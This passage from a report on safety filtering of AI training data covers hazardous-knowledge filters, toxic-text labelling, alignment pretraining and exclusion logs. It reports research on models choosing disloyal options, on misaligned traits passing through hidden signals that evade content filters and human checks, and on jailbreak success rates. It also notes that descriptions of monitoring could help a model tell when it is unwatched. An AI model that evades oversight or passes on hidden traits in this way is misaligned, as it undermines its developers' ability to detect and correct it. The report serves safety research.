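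That argument leads to a more general objection. If a model can look up whatever the filter removed, the company needs guardrails to stop the model from helping with dangerous requests, and if those guardrails work, the filter adds nothing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* offers a possible answer. A model that doesn't know a subject has to look things up and reason about them at length, which gives the guardrails much more text in which to detect a problem. This is plausible, but Rathi and Radford did not test it.

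Another worry is that a capable enough model could work out the missing knowledge from the science left in its training data. In experiments so far, however, filtering has had more effect on larger models. But the largest of these had only a few billion parameters, and none could reason like a current frontier model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

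O'Brien and Wei also consider different kinds of models. A company with a closed model can combine several safeguards and suspend accounts, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on a user's own computer. O'Brien's case for filtering is therefore strongest for open-weight models, where the alternatives are even weaker.

O'Brien (2026) has become less confident in filtering even for open-weight models. He wrote in the autumn that it is not enough on its own, because attackers can retrain these models or put the filtered information in the prompt. He worried that *Deep Ignorance* had given "a too rosy picture" and should have emphasized more how its safeguard fails. In the paper, he had played down search tools because a person could use them without a model. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the chatbots of 2025, because agents save even skilled people a great deal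 of work. He wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it in a prompt, though no such method exists yet.

### One model for the public and one for scientists

There is less of a trade-off between safety and useful science if different users can have different models. In his reply to Wei, O'Brien suggested training a model on filtered data and then making two versions. Nearly all users would get the first. The second would be trained further on the removed data and available only to registered users, such as biologists.

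*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* provides some support for this plan. It found that a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently without starting again, and it predicts that doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. The protein study makes that prediction doubtful for small models, since whatever makes restoring knowledge easy for the developer also helps an attacker. The plan is therefore better suited to companies that keep both versions on their own servers.

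Knowledge localisation is another way to get two versions, without removing any data. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the dangerous subject, and training on text about that subject adjusts mainly the reserved part. The developer can delete this part before release, or keep it for trusted users. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed an early version, called gradient routing, in 2024. Shilov and colleagues, who tried to keep a model from learning Spanish, developed it further.

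The main attraction of localisation over filtering is that it may cope better with mislabelled data. When a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With localisation, the part of the model reserved for dangerous knowledge already predicts such text well, so the model may rely on that part for unlabelled examples too. Deleting it would then remove what the model learned from them. But an attacker can still retrain the rest of the model, and anyone who steals the model before the deletion gets the dangerous knowledge as well.

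*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes token inoculation, a method that deliberately keeps hazardous knowledge in the model but puts a marker before each hazardous sentence during further pretraining. This is meant to make it easier to control what the model does with that knowledge without damaging the legitimate science that shares its vocabulary. The method could suit a company worried about losing useful biology, as Wei is. It offers less for an open-weight release, because someone could still extract the knowledge.

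### What developers say they filter

Large developers filter out some dangerous knowledge but disclose very little about the filtering. In the model card for the open-weight model it released in 2025, OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content it had built for GPT-4o. A researcher quoted in the article attributes the companies' secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

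*Deep Ignorance* looked at documents from several developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, how, or with what result. The makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open were more specific, probably because it is easier to name a group of viruses than to describe a kind of web page.

In the most prominent recent case, the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable open-weight model (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company cut hacking data before releasing the model's parameters (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The announcement explained how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software, which is more than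 most developers disclose.

However, Moonshot may not have filtered the pretraining data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed the data only from that later training, the base model could still contain what it learned about hacking from the web, and the experiments with other safeguards suggest that such knowledge is easy to revive. K3's weights are also open, so an attacker could start from the older model instead.

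O'Brien found the results on Moonshot's private tests weak and worried that headlines would make the safeguard sound stronger than it is. To judge the safeguard, outsiders would need to know when in training the company removed the data and how much retraining it takes to restore the ability.

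## Is it better to remove toxic text, or to label or rewrite it?

A model that has never read how to make a nerve agent will struggle to explain it, but abuse consists mostly of ordinary words, so a model that has read few insults can still write one. A model also has to recognise abuse when a user asks it to moderate a forum or asks whether a message from an ex-partner is a threat. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models seemed to refuse medical questions because they looked unfamiliar, but this wouldn't work for a threat written in everyday language.

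### What filtering does to detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently selected data. To test toxicity filters, they scored documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. Models trained on more strictly filtered data produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. They were also slightly worse at answering ordinary questions.

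| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The last row shows an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic text and also gave the best results on every test of toxicity identification. Longpre and colleagues point out that stricter filters left the models with less training data, which may explain some of the losses. It can't explain all of them, because the inverse filter removed more text than the 0.9 threshold did and performance still rose. Toxic text can also be well written. In the Pile, another corpus they used, books had the highest toxicity scores and were among the best-written material.

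### Adding toxic text on purpose

Those models had no safety training, which nearly every chatbot now gets. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct afterwards. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. Every model got the same amount of clean text.

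They then corrected the models in several ways. One method, steering, finds patterns in a model's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activity away from the toxic patterns as the model writes. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts from two sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

| Later correction | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean data | RTP, 10% 4chan |
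|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the corrections in the table it was less toxic. With steering, toxicity was lowest with about 10% 4chan posts and rose again above that.

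The last row overstates the benefit, because strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's ordinary writing. Its perplexity on ordinary web text rose from about 14 to 25, compared with 18 for the clean model under the same steering. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, since both had a perplexity of 17 to 18. In that comparison, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RTP (14.3 against 13.3).

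Li and colleagues think the explanation lies in how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so concepts must share them. If each concept *i* has a direction vᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

An entanglement value of 0 means a pattern's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another one or its opposite. If a model has seen little abuse, its direction for abuse might nearly coincide with its direction for slang, and steering it away from abuse would then make it stiff and formal. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activity also detected toxicity slightly better when the model had been trained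 on 4chan.

A developer could get some of this benefit without deliberately adding toxic text. When 4chan posts made up 5% of the training data, preference training lowered the scores to 33.9 and 19.9, still lower than the clean model's. An unfiltered crawl may already contain nearly that share of toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues classed 4.1% of raw Common Crawl pages as toxic, though they used a different definition.

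The case for keeping toxic text depends on the correction staying in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn off steering, and without it the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. The evidence that keeping toxic text makes a model harder to jailbreak is also weak. An automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests to the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% to the steered clean model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

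### Labels, rewriting and refusals

A developer can keep toxic text in the dataset and add a control label to each passage. Software scores the passage for toxicity and puts the result in front of it, as a number or a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." During training, the model learns what kind of text follows each label. When the model is in use, the developer puts the non-toxic label before the place where the model starts writing.

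Li and colleagues tried both forms. With the sentence, toxicity on ToxiGen was 19.0, compared with 32.1 for the clean model with an ordinary instruction to be respectful. On RTP the difference was small, 30.1 compared with 31.0.

The researchers behind *Safety Pretraining* combined a different kind of label with rewriting and refusals, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the results. They prepared the data as follows:

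1. Two classifiers score each text for harm from 0 to 5, and the higher score counts.
2. A language model rewrites texts with scores of 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. It uses 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures.
3. It turns the worst texts, with scores of 4 or 5, into conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
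4. It turns those conversations into "moral education", articles on why such behaviour is wrong.
5. In the version with labels, software also scatters a special marker through harmful text, at 5% of positions.

When the finished model writes an answer, the software keeps several possible continuations at each step and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each one. It discards the half where the marker is most likely, then continues with the most probable of the rest.

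Rewriting toxic text can lose facts as well as preserve them. One published rewrite turns a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a dialogue. A child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynching was a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. The part of the dialogue printed in the paper leaves out the city and the year.

All the models resisted nearly every harmful request straight after safety training. The researchers therefore fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, which can weaken safety training, and tested them again.

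| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus markers used to steer answers | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text, with a score of 0, made the model slightly less safe than training on everything. Most toxicity filters are much less strict, so this isn't evidence against removing only the worst pages. The researchers credit moral education with the largest gain, but their own figures show a gain of 5.1 points from moral education and 8.5 from refusals. They added the measures one after another, so each gain could depend on what was already in the data.

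The marker has to be in the pretraining data to work well. When the researchers introduced it only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. The marker also protects a model only while the software uses it to choose between continuations, and someone running an open-weight model can switch to ordinary sampling. The gains from rewriting and refusals don't depend on special software, so those methods suit open-weight models better.

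### When to introduce these measures

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data and model size to find the best time to start safety interventions. The team overlaps with that of *Safety Pretraining*, so this isn't an independent check. They trained models on only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, then added the rewritten text and refusals, with or without markers. The 100% model therefore trained on filtered data throughout.

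With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before any safety training, and the fully filtered model was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at about 20% worked best. When the software used the markers to choose its answers, including them from the beginning worked better. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs some general knowledge before it can learn from lessons about harm, whereas its association between the marker and harmful text gets stronger with more training. They did not test either explanation.

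The fully filtered model also did worse on a trivia test, answering 6.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on rewritten text from the start. But average scores over seven tests differed by only about a point. Models that started on synthetic text later were also trained on less of it, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate, although the safest models weren't simply those trained on the most.

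### Would a larger model need filters at all?

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filters for text quality stop helping when a developer has enough computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. The filters included a test for English, a test for repetition and two widely used combinations of quality filters. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times.

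Most of the filters improved the smallest models. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually outperformed those trained on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models could tolerate added strings of random letters, and they even benefited from pages with the words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

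For a full 240-trillion-token crawl, the researchers estimate that using no filter would become the best option at about 10³⁰ training operations, roughly 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for the largest current training runs. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens.

Mohri and colleagues assessed the models' quality by measuring how well they predicted clean and educational text and answered benchmark questions. They did not test whether the models insulted people or helped with crimes, and they did no safety training. They theorize that a large model can process bad text separately from good text, so the bad text doesn't interfere. Such a model could write a good encyclopedia entry and still produce fluent abuse when a prompt resembled an abusive forum.

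The finding weakens the claim that a toxicity filter improves the model enough in other ways to make up for the text it removes. With enough computing power, even poor pages are useful for training, so the developer needs a safety reason to remove them. For dangerous knowledge, the finding is, if anything, a reason to filter more carefully, because it fits Rathi and Radford's worry about what very capable models could learn from the pages a filter misses.

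### Text about AI that misbehaves

Pretraining data also contains novels, news and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model might learn from them that AI assistants behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four 6.9-billion-parameter language models. For one model, they used word lists to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For two others, they left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly or well.

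They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. Some scenarios came from articles and had matching synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks and had none. The table gives the share of bad choices before any safety training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
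|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI misbehaviour helped, but adding examples of an AI behaving well helped much more, and the examples worked just as well on scenarios they didn't cover. Using both methods gave about the same result as adding the examples alone. A filter for AI misbehaviour might also remove many of these examples, because they describe an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it.

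A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may reflect little more than guessing and are weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models malicious. The low scores are more informative, but picking the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

The advantage remained after safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, which fits Li and colleagues' idea that some bad text makes later correction easier. Good examples were nearly as effective when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, so a developer could try this on an existing model. Scores on general tests fell by two to four percentage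 points.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that teaching models good behaviour during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller set of selected text, improved them under favourable conditions. However, the lessons carried over inconsistently to behaviour the training hadn't demonstrated, and small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override them. Most of the experiments used one fairly simple scenario, and the researchers acknowledge that a better setup might improve the results.

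Tice and colleagues still see some use for filtering. For example, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when it isn't being monitored. These descriptions seem a better target than fiction about evil robots, because they are a kind of dangerous knowledge and filtering them out would remove much less than 9.3% of the data.

### Harm that isn't in the words

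Rewriting, refusals and synthetic examples all involve training one model on text written by another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that such text can pass on the writing model's traits even when it appears unrelated to them. They call this subliminal learning and first described it in 2025.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model, the "student", on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

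The same thing happened with worse traits. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model behave badly in other ways. They had it write number lists and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, and some of those answers called for violence. Another student was trained on the misaligned model's solutions to school maths problems, after a filter had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. About 8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers.

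A better content filter might not help. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither language models prompted to look for the traits nor people who read many of the examples could reliably find them. The signal seems to be slight statistical patterns that only a closely related model picks up. When the training data was number lists, the effect generally disappeared if the teacher and student came from different original models.

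The researchers also proved a related mathematical result. Suppose a teacher and student start with identical parameters, and one small training step changes the teacher's parameters by Δ_T. If the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher on any data at all, its own change Δ_S satisfies

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher, and almost always moves at least slightly towards it. The proof covers one small step and doesn't show how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

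How much this matters in practice is disputed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open-weight models the effect depends on training a LoRA adaptor. It was strongest with medium-sized adaptors and vanished when they trained all the model's parameters instead. It also depended on the system prompt. One student chose the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original 8.9%. They could not examine OpenAI's models in the same way because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

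However, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general finding for animal preferences in one open-weight model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that another team found that ordinary language, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between models with different designs. This matters because rewriting produces ordinary language. In *Safety Pretraining*, a Llama model rewrote text that was used to train a model of a different design, which would be reassuring if traits passed only between closely related models.

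The researchers acknowledge in a press release from Nature Asia that favourite animals are simple traits. Nobody has shown that rewriting web pages transmits anything harmful. It is still sensible to test the rewriting model for bad behaviour first, and to choose one unrelated to the model being trained. If the rewriting model later turns out to have been misaligned, the developer should replace all the text it wrote, because filtering out bad content is not enough.

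### Choosing a treatment

For a general-purpose language model that will get safety training, removing all toxic text looks like a mistake. It weakens the model's ability to detect toxicity, can make the model easier to misuse, and often removes harmless writing by minorities. A model that teaches small children to read may need a much stricter filter. The table applies to general-purpose models.

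| Content | Treatment | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Remove | The law requires it, whatever the effect on the model |
| Detailed knowledge of how to make weapons | Remove | Good in small models, but retraining or a search tool can restore the knowledge |
| Plain abuse | Keep a small share, preferably with labels | Moderate for keeping it, from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters; mixed for labels |
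| Harmful text that also contains useful facts | Rewrite, and add examples of refusal | Moderate, but from overlapping teams using models of one size |
| News, history and research about abuse | Keep | Indirect, since nobody has compared models trained with and without these pages alone |
| Stories and articles about AI misbehaving | Keep, and add examples of good behaviour | Limited to simple tests, and later training may undo the benefit |
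| Details of how developers monitor AI models | Remove | None yet, only a plausible argument |
| Text written by a misaligned model | Remove, even if it looks harmless | Good for closely related models under some training methods, disputed for others |

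## What must a record of exclusions contain, and who can check it?

An auditor who notices that a web page is missing from a training set will want to know why the developer removed it, what else the same rule removed, whether somebody could repeat the process and get the same result, and whether the page survives in another copy or in data made from it. The developer can answer only if it recorded the right facts in an exclusion log when it removed the page.

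To explain a removal, the log must include the exclusion criterion and its version, the filter's version, the item's score, the threshold in force, the decision and its date. If a person made the decision, the log must also include a code that identifies the reviewer without revealing their name, so that an auditor can notice if one reviewer removes twice as much as the others.

The log must be searchable by rule, so that an auditor who finds one wrongly removed clinic page can check what else the same rule removed, which may be 400 other pages. To repeat the process, the auditor needs the dataset version, the code and, if a language model made the judgement, the exact model and prompt. The log must also keep the original answer, because a language model or a tired reviewer, unlike a word list, may not give the same answer again. Since the same page can appear at several addresses, tracing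 copies requires an identifier based on the content, such as a hash.

### Two complete entries

These invented entries are for the homework helper for teenagers. One records a removed forum post, and the other records a request kept as a test case.

| Field | Removed item | Item kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and date | 48,213; 14 October 2026 | 48,377; 15 October 2026 |
| Item identifier (hash) | 9c41…e7 | 27fa…03 |
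| Near-duplicates | Group G-1182, three pages | None |
| Source | Public dieting forum, crawled June 2026 | Written in Spanish by a tester |
| Dataset version | Training data 3.2 | Test set 1.4 |
| Criterion | Self-harm 2.1, disordered eating | Self-harm 2.1, disordered eating |
| Tool | Transformer classifier 5.0 | Transformer classifier 5.0 |
| Score | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Threshold | Remove at 0.95, review at 0.50 | Same, but for training data only |
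| Reviewer code | R-07 | R-12 |
| Decision | Remove | Keep for testing, bar from training |
| Reason | Praises a five-day fast and invites others to join | Fills the cell for severe Spanish role-play |
| Derived data | Two generated quiz questions, both deleted | None permitted |
| Appeal | None | None |
| Reversal | None | None; recheck in October 2027 |

The classifier alone would have kept the forum post, so the reviewer's reason is the only explanation for its removal. An automatic filter would have deleted the test request, which has a higher score. The next engineer can read in its entry why it was kept.

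If the person who wrote the forum post appeals and wins, the developer should add a new entry that reverses entry 48,213 and leave the original unchanged, so that an auditor can see both decisions.

### When the criterion changes

Suppose a doctor points out that version 2.1 of a criterion removes recovery diaries, which describe fasting in order to warn against it, so the developer writes version 2.2 to keep them. Because this change only loosens the criterion, the developer can look up the documents removed under version 2.1, say 18,000 of two million, and recheck just those.

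Version 2.3 then adds posts that promote muscle-building drugs to the exclusion rule. Any of the nearly two million kept documents might now meet the rule, so the developer has to run the filter over all of them again.

Changing a threshold takes less work if the developer also saved the scores of the documents it kept. To lower the review threshold from 0.50 to 0.40, the developer then only has to look up the documents that scored between those values. Reflection AI attaches quality signals and classifier scores to every web document early in its pipeline so that later steps can select documents differently, and developers could store safety scores the same way.

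Reversing a removal also requires the removed text. A developer who destroys each item immediately can't correct a mistake unless the original is still online. It makes sense to keep most removed items, but not illegal ones, in restricted storage for a fixed period.

### Copies, rewrites and trained models

Deduplication can bring a removed page back. For its Beam model, Reflection AI reduced 245 billion raw web pages to 97 billion documents by comparing MD5 hashes of page text. Suppose a harmful page appears at three addresses, deduplication keeps one copy, and the developer deletes that copy by its address. When the developer rebuilds the dataset from the raw crawl, deduplication may keep one of the other two. The developer should therefore block the content's hash and its near-duplicates before deduplication starts.

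Rewritten text is harder to trace. Reflection AI turns research papers into exercises, rewrites technical passages as tutorials and discussions, and combines related ideas into multi-step problems. If it later removed one of the papers, the paper's hash would not match the exercises made from it. Each derived item therefore needs a list of identifiers for the texts it was made from, so that the developer can find everything derived from a removed document.

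How a developer should treat the derived items depends on why it removed the parent. If the parent was illegal, the developer should remove everything made from it too. If the parent was a news page removed for its insults, a summary without them can probably stay. If a problem was built from four papers, one of which describes a dangerous method, a person needs to check whether the problem still contains that method.

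A trained model is also derived from the data. Reflection AI fixes the order of its pretraining data before training starts and links every stretch of text to its source document. With this record, a developer could work out which training steps included a particular page. The company can also replace data that a running job has not reached yet, which it calls tail-patching. It describes tail-patching as a way to add new data, but the same method could remove later repeats of a harmful document. Beam's training data repeats text 1.73 times on average.

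Removing an item from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The log should therefore list the model versions trained on each removed item. Nobody could have compiled such a list for LAION-5B when LAION withdrew it, because anyone could download the dataset.

### Logging billions of removals

The Dolma 3 pipeline removed about 214 billion web documents before deduplication. At 300 bytes an entry, a complete log would take 64 terabytes, and most entries would be for pages that were too short or too repetitive. Logging only the 2.3 billion documents that the web-address rule removed for safety would take a manageable 0.7 terabytes.

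A sensible compromise is to log each safety removal separately and keep one record per rule for everything else. Each rule's record contains the code version, the input dataset, the number of documents before and after filtering, and a breakdown by language and source. As long as the raw crawl still exists, someone can rerun the code to regenerate the full list of removed documents.

The developer should also keep a sample of each rule's removals, including their text, and an auditor should control how the sample is drawn. For example, after the developer has fixed the log, the auditor can pick five characters at random, and the sample is every item whose hash ends in those characters. This prevents the developer from leaving out embarrassing items. With hexadecimal hashes, the sample would contain about one item in a million, or roughly 2,200 of the 2.3 billion, which is enough to estimate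 the share of mistaken removals to within about two percentage points.

### How chained hashes reveal later edits

A developer facing a lawsuit might be tempted to edit an old entry. Chained hashes make such an edit detectable. Each entry gets a code, or link, computed from the entry and the previous link:

linkₙ = H(linkₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

H is a cryptographic hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. In a toy version with small numbers, each link is the remainder after dividing (31 × previous link + entry) by 997, starting from a link of 0.

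| Position | Original entry | Original link | Edited entry | New link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 413 | 413 |
| 2 | 58 | 866 | 58 | 897 |
| 3 | 903 | 830 | 903 | 794 |

Changing the first entry by one changes every link after it. Someone could easily find another set of entries that ends in 830 with the toy formula, but doing the same with a real hash function is practically impossible.

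The developer could still recompute all the links after an edit. To make this detectable, it should send the latest link to an outsider every week. If the outsider's copy of a link is 830 and the log now produces 794 for that link, somebody has changed the log.

A related structure called a Merkle tree lets an auditor check a large log without downloading all of it. The developer hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 11 million, the developer has to supply only 24 other hashes, one for each level of the tree.

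Neither structure reveals a false reason that someone entered at the time, or a removal that nobody logged. Comparing document counts with the log can catch unlogged removals. If two million documents went into the filter and 1,982,000 came out, the log should list 18,000 removals. If it lists only 17,400, the other 600 documents are unaccounted for.

### What the log should leave out

A list of web addresses sorted by their scores for nerve-agent chemistry would help a poisoner find the most relevant pages. Replacing the addresses with ordinary hashes doesn't prevent this, because anyone with a copy of the same crawl can hash every address in it and look for matches. Short personal details are even easier to recover from their hashes. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a good graphics card can hash all of them in seconds.

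A keyed hash is safer because the developer mixes a secret key into each calculation, so nobody without the key can test a guess. But other people who hold the dataset can't use the log to clean their own copies, which they could do with LAION's release.

Publishing a cleaned dataset can also reveal what the developer removed, because anyone with the old version can compare the two. If the developer removed only the dangerous items, the comparison would identify them. In Re-LAION-5B, the 2,236 known links are hidden among tens of millions of other removed entries.

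For CSAM, the log must never contain the image or a thumbnail. It can hold a cryptographic hash, the list that matched, the date and the hotline report number. A perceptual hash is riskier because a neural network can reconstruct a blurred version of some images from their PhotoDNA hashes, as the researcher Anish Athalye showed in 2021. The image's web address should go in the hotline report, not in a log that engineers can read.

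Immediately deleting a file that appears to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM) isn't always the right response. US law requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and, since 2024, to keep the reported material for a year. A dataset developer that isn't such a provider may have no legal basis for keeping the file, so it should get legal advice before its first scan.

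An unalterable log can also conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. But the log may contain the address of a page that somebody wants removed, and deleting that entry would break the chain. One solution is to encrypt the personal details in each entry with a separate key and chain only the encrypted version. Destroying the key makes the details unreadable without changing the chain, though a regulator might not always accept this as erasure.

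The developer also has to keep some record of an erased page, or the next crawl will collect it again. Keyed hashes of the page's address and text are enough to block it, unless both change.

Different people should therefore have different levels of access to the record. The public can see the criteria, counts and error rates. An auditor who has signed an agreement can see entries and samples. Only a hotline or the police should get anything that leads to an abusive image.

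### Datasheets, data cards and machine-readable formats

Dataset documentation is the part of the record meant for wider reading. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the one supplied with an electronic component. The datasheet's questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question is whether the developer kept the raw data as well as the cleaned version. An auditor would need the raw data to repeat the filtering. Data Cards, which Google researchers described in 2022, organise similar information in layers, so that a reader can start with a summary and go on to the details.

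Both are written for people. Croissant, a format that MLCommons released in 2024, puts a dataset's description into standard fields that software can read. A program could search thousands of datasets for those with no description of how their makers cleaned them, or check whether a new version has the same files as the old one.

None of these replaces an exclusion log. A developer could truthfully answer a datasheet's question about cleaning with "We removed harmful content with an automated classifier," but nobody could check that answer. To make it useful, the developer would have to add the criterion for removal, the classifier's version, the number of items removed and an estimate of how many harmful items the classifier missed.

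### Searching the data from outside

If a developer publishes the data, outsiders can check some of its claims without a log. Mendu and colleagues examined a million pages from each corpus, a tiny sample. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, instead made about 1.5 terabytes of training text fully searchable. The text, in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, came from the Swiss AI project's filtered version of FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus.

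They used Elasticsearch, an ordinary search engine program. It builds an inverted index, which lists, for each word, the documents that contain it and its position in them. An auditor can search for an exact phrase, several words together or misspelled versions of a word, and each result includes the document's web address. Indexing the 634 gigabytes of German text took about eight hours, plus six more to merge the parts, and no process used more than six gigabytes of memory.

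Most searches took a fraction of a second. According to the abstract, all of them took less than two seconds, but searches that allow for misspellings averaged 3.5 seconds on the German index. That is still fast enough to check a complaint during a phone call with the complainant.

The researchers searched this text for slurs and other offensive terms from a dictionary. They also indexed an English corpus, FineWeb-edu-score-2, and searched parts of it with the same dictionary and a separate list of misinformation phrases. The results are a poor measure of how much harmful text remains:

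- A search for a rude German phrase meaning "shut your face" returned a shop selling mugs with the phrase on them.
- In the English corpus, results for "vaccines cause autism" included pages that make the claim and pages that refute it.
- A search of the English corpus for "transtrender", a hostile term for some transgender people, found an investment company called Transtrend.

The offensive terms in German, French and Italian averaged between about 4,500 and 9,400 results each, depending on the language and type of search. Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 by default, so common terms may have many more matches than these averages reflect.

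Outsiders can use such an index to find content the filter missed, such as a leaked phone number or a known weapons recipe. To find wrongly removed pages, they would also need an index of the unfiltered corpus, because the first index contains only what the filter kept. Comparing the two would show which pages were removed, but not which rule removed them.

Most companies won't publish their training data, but they could offer a limited lookup service. Altemir Marinas and colleagues compare their index with a Bloom filter, a compact table that can show only that an item is absent from a set or may be present. They regard this as a severe limitation for research, but a Bloom filter would be useful for an exclusion log because the author of a page could ask whether the developer had removed it without seeing the rest of the list. The company would have to limit the number of queries to stop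 someone from testing every address on the web.

### What the Beam report discloses

Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam shows that a company can disclose a lot about its data filters and still disclose little about filtering for safety. The safety chapter runs to about forty pages, nearly all on training and testing the model, with one paragraph on removing unsafe material from the pretraining data.

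| | Repeated text in scanned PDFs | Low-quality web text | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Repeated lines, words and table rows, runaway counting | Text that scores badly on rules and classifiers for each subject | "Not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data |
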